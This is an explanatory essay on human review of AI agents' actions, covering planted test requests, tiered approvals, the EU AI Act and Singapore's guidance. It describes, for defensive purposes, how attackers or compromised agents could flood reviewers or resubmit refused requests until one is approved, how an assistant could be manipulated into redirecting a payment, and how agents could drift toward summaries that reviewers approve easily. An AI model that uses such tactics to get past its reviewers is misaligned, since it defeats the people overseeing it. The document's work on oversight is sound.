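Planting bad requests is the most direct way to measure how carefully reviewers check requests, because the company knows these should be rejected. Airports test X-ray screeners the same way, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. As in Anthropic's tester study, the planted action must never run, even if the reviewer approves it.

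A company could also use planted requests to decide where to set the load limit. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of them at 12 requests an hour and 60% at 24. The company would need about 80 planted requests at each load to have a good chance of detecting that difference. With five reviewers each getting one planted request a day, this would take 32 working days. A small team may never collect enough data to tell whether a reviewer's misses are due to fatigue or chance.

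The framework also recommends replaying real cases. Reviewers with plenty of time first judge which requests in an old set were bad. The company then mixes these requests into the normal queue. If the unhurried reviewers found 20 bad requests and reviewers under normal load catch 12, working conditions probably explain most of the eight misses. This method doesn't count flaws that even unhurried reviewers can't see.

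When several agents share a task, judging single requests isn't enough. The framework suggests giving reviewers a finished piece of work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. How accurately and quickly they do this shows whether people can still follow the agents' work.

Mitchell and colleagues would let a missed planted test case trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break after one miss causes little disruption, but retraining would be excessive, since a reviewer who catches 80% of planted cases misses one in five on average.

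### Sorting, first checks and timeouts

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells tools for building agents and publishes advice on approvals in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The document sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk ones run while an operator gets a notice, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. Software at the gate enforces the tiers, so an agent can't ignore them.

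*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes that a person review any action that is new, reaches outside the organisation or comes with low confidence. This helps with actions that nobody has classified correctly yet, but a newly deployed agent will produce many such actions.

Reversibility can be hard to judge beforehand. A company can restore a deleted file until the last backup expires, and it can correct a wrong price until a customer pays it. The middle tier assumes that someone reads the notice while the action can still be reversed. If an operator gets 300 notices a day and ignores them, no one reviews the medium-risk actions.

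AWS also recommends an automated first check that blocks actions that break a written policy, so that people see only the ambiguous cases. This check saves little time if most requests are harmless. If two requests in a hundred break a policy, the reviewer still gets the other 98. Reviewers save much more time when tiers let harmless actions run without review, or when an automated reviewer such as auto mode can approve actions as well as block them.

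AWS advises setting a timeout after which an unanswered request passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. A second reviewer helps if the first is away. If the same failure has overloaded both, passing requests on only moves the backlog, and two teams that back each other up could then send the same request back and forth. The safe default depends on the action, because a refusal can itself do harm. An agent that asks again after every refusal adds to the load, so the approval gate should limit repeat requests.

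AWS also recommends an alarm on queue length and a log of each reviewer's name, reasons and time of decision. Writing down reasons takes time too, and a log of copied phrases is weak evidence of careful review. AWS presents all this as best practice and reports no tests of it.

### Overwhelming a reviewer on purpose

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats overload as something an attacker can cause. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as the tenth of 17 threats. In one scenario, an attacker floods reviewers with tasks, false deadlines and complicated decisions until they approve something they should have stopped. In another, the attacker tampers with the approval screen to hide important information.

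OWASP recommends ranking the queue by risk, automating low-risk approvals, spreading work among reviewers and capping how often agents can send requests. The cap should apply to each agent separately. With a shared cap of 30 requests an hour, one compromised agent could use up the whole allowance and shut out the others. With a cap of six an hour for each agent, it could add at most 48 requests in an eight-hour shift. Requests above the cap have to wait or be refused, since letting them through would reward an agent for flooding the queue.

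The group also tells companies to look for requests that reviewers first refused and later approved under suspicious conditions. These could reveal an agent that keeps resubmitting a request until it reaches a tired or less careful reviewer.

OWASP also recommends AI-written summaries to help reviewers decide faster, but this is riskier. In Anthropic's study with data analysts, people adopted an agent's arguments without noticing its influence, and a summary written by the agent requesting approval could influence reviewers in the same way. A list of what the action would change, produced by separate software, should be safer.

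### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Coding agents like the engineer's would usually not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

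Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no maximum number of decisions or agents per reviewer. The nearest thing to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule does not limit how many matches they may have to check in an hour.

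A regulator could still treat overload as a violation. If an applicant-screening system sends one employee 600 recommendations a day, she has 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. It would be hard to argue that she can interpret every recommendation and decide when to disregard one. But the company can't know beforehand how many recommendations a day would be acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general, which specify what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

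These duties don't apply yet. A law that amended the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to begin. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

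### Singapore's guidance for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a non-binding framework specifically for AI agents, covering all industries. According to Claw Times, it asks organisations to limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks and insurers, helped financial firms develop a more detailed design called SAFR. Before an agent acts, software checks the action against the agent's identity, its authority and the firm's risk limits. According to Fintech News Singapore, the software then carries out the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring. Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and others contributed examples of its use. Such examples can show that the design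 fits into a payment system, but judging how well people review actions would require counting the bad actions they caught and missed.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

MAS issued general guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They include human oversight among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The risk assessment covers how much autonomy a system has, The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the guidelines cover AI agents and that the controls for a system's whole life cycle apply from 7 October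 2028. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance about agents.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Load limits and planted requests are meant to protect the attention of reviewers who are already capable. Bainbridge's irony of automation suggests that reviewers may not stay capable, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who only approve steps also lose track of what the system is doing.

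They add that this could affect the agents too. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate new versions. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary faster than one that raises doubts. If training counts that approval as success, later agents will produce more such summaries, which will make careful review even harder. Each step is plausible, but the researchers present the loop as a risk and give no measurements of it from a deployed system.

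Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that go beyond the approval screen. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Companies would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends leaving some decisions to people so that they maintain their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to have no stake in the approval and no targets that reward volume. But the engineer who wants a feature finished is often the one who understands it best, so a more independent reviewer may know less.

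Most of these measures use up reviewing time. In the earlier example, a reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour and receives 24, so requests take an average of ten minutes from arrival to decision. A ten-minute break every hour reduces her capacity to 25, and the average rises to an hour unless the rest makes her faster. If she has to spend thirty seconds on a question before every decision, her capacity falls to 24 and the backlog grows without limit. If only one request in ten comes with the question, the average rises to just over eleven minutes. A company with busy reviewers therefore has to cut the number of requests before it can adopt most of these measures.

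Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine user judges a list of results, whereas an agent's overseer has to authorise actions within a plan already under way. The difference is real but doesn't show that adaptation will fail. They respond to the claim that better explanations will solve the problem by arguing that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and do nothing about long shifts. They also doubt that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

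### Replacing approvals with limits

Others would ask people for far fewer approvals. IBM (2026), which sells AI systems to companies, argues that agents act too fast for anyone to review every action, so people should set the limits agents work within. SAFR starts from the same premise, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026).

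In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while the AI model's usage made up 20% to 25%. Halving the oversight would therefore save at least 35% of those costs, while halving the price of the model would save at most 12.5%. The finding covers one kind of agent and comes second-hand from a vendor's executive. Pan thinks a bank should be able to say what risk each approval reduces, though he doesn't want to abolish approvals.

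A limit suits actions that can be defined exactly in software. A company might let an agent pay approved suppliers up to $500 at a time and $5,000 a day. A person reviews the rule once, so payments within it don't wait in a queue, and it applies at any hour. It can also be more reliable than a reviewer. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker makes an assistant replace a supplier's bank details, and the user trusts the assistant and sends the money. A rule would stop this if it checked the account number against an approved list, not just the supplier's name.

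Limits work less well for agents with broad tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Risk assessors then either refuse to approve the agent or confine it to narrow procedures, which removes much of its value. The framework mentions having agents submit their plans for approval as a possible solution, but those plans would again need a reviewer.

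Mitchell and colleagues include limits set in advance among their remedies, to save attention for decisions that need judgement. They disagree with the strongest version of the opposing view, in which people design the rules and then step back. Someone still has to notice when a rule no longer fits, and a person who hasn't watched the agents work for a year may miss this. People also set limits carelessly. Many of the standing permissions that Claude Code users wrote let the agent run any Python program, so they barely limit what it can do.
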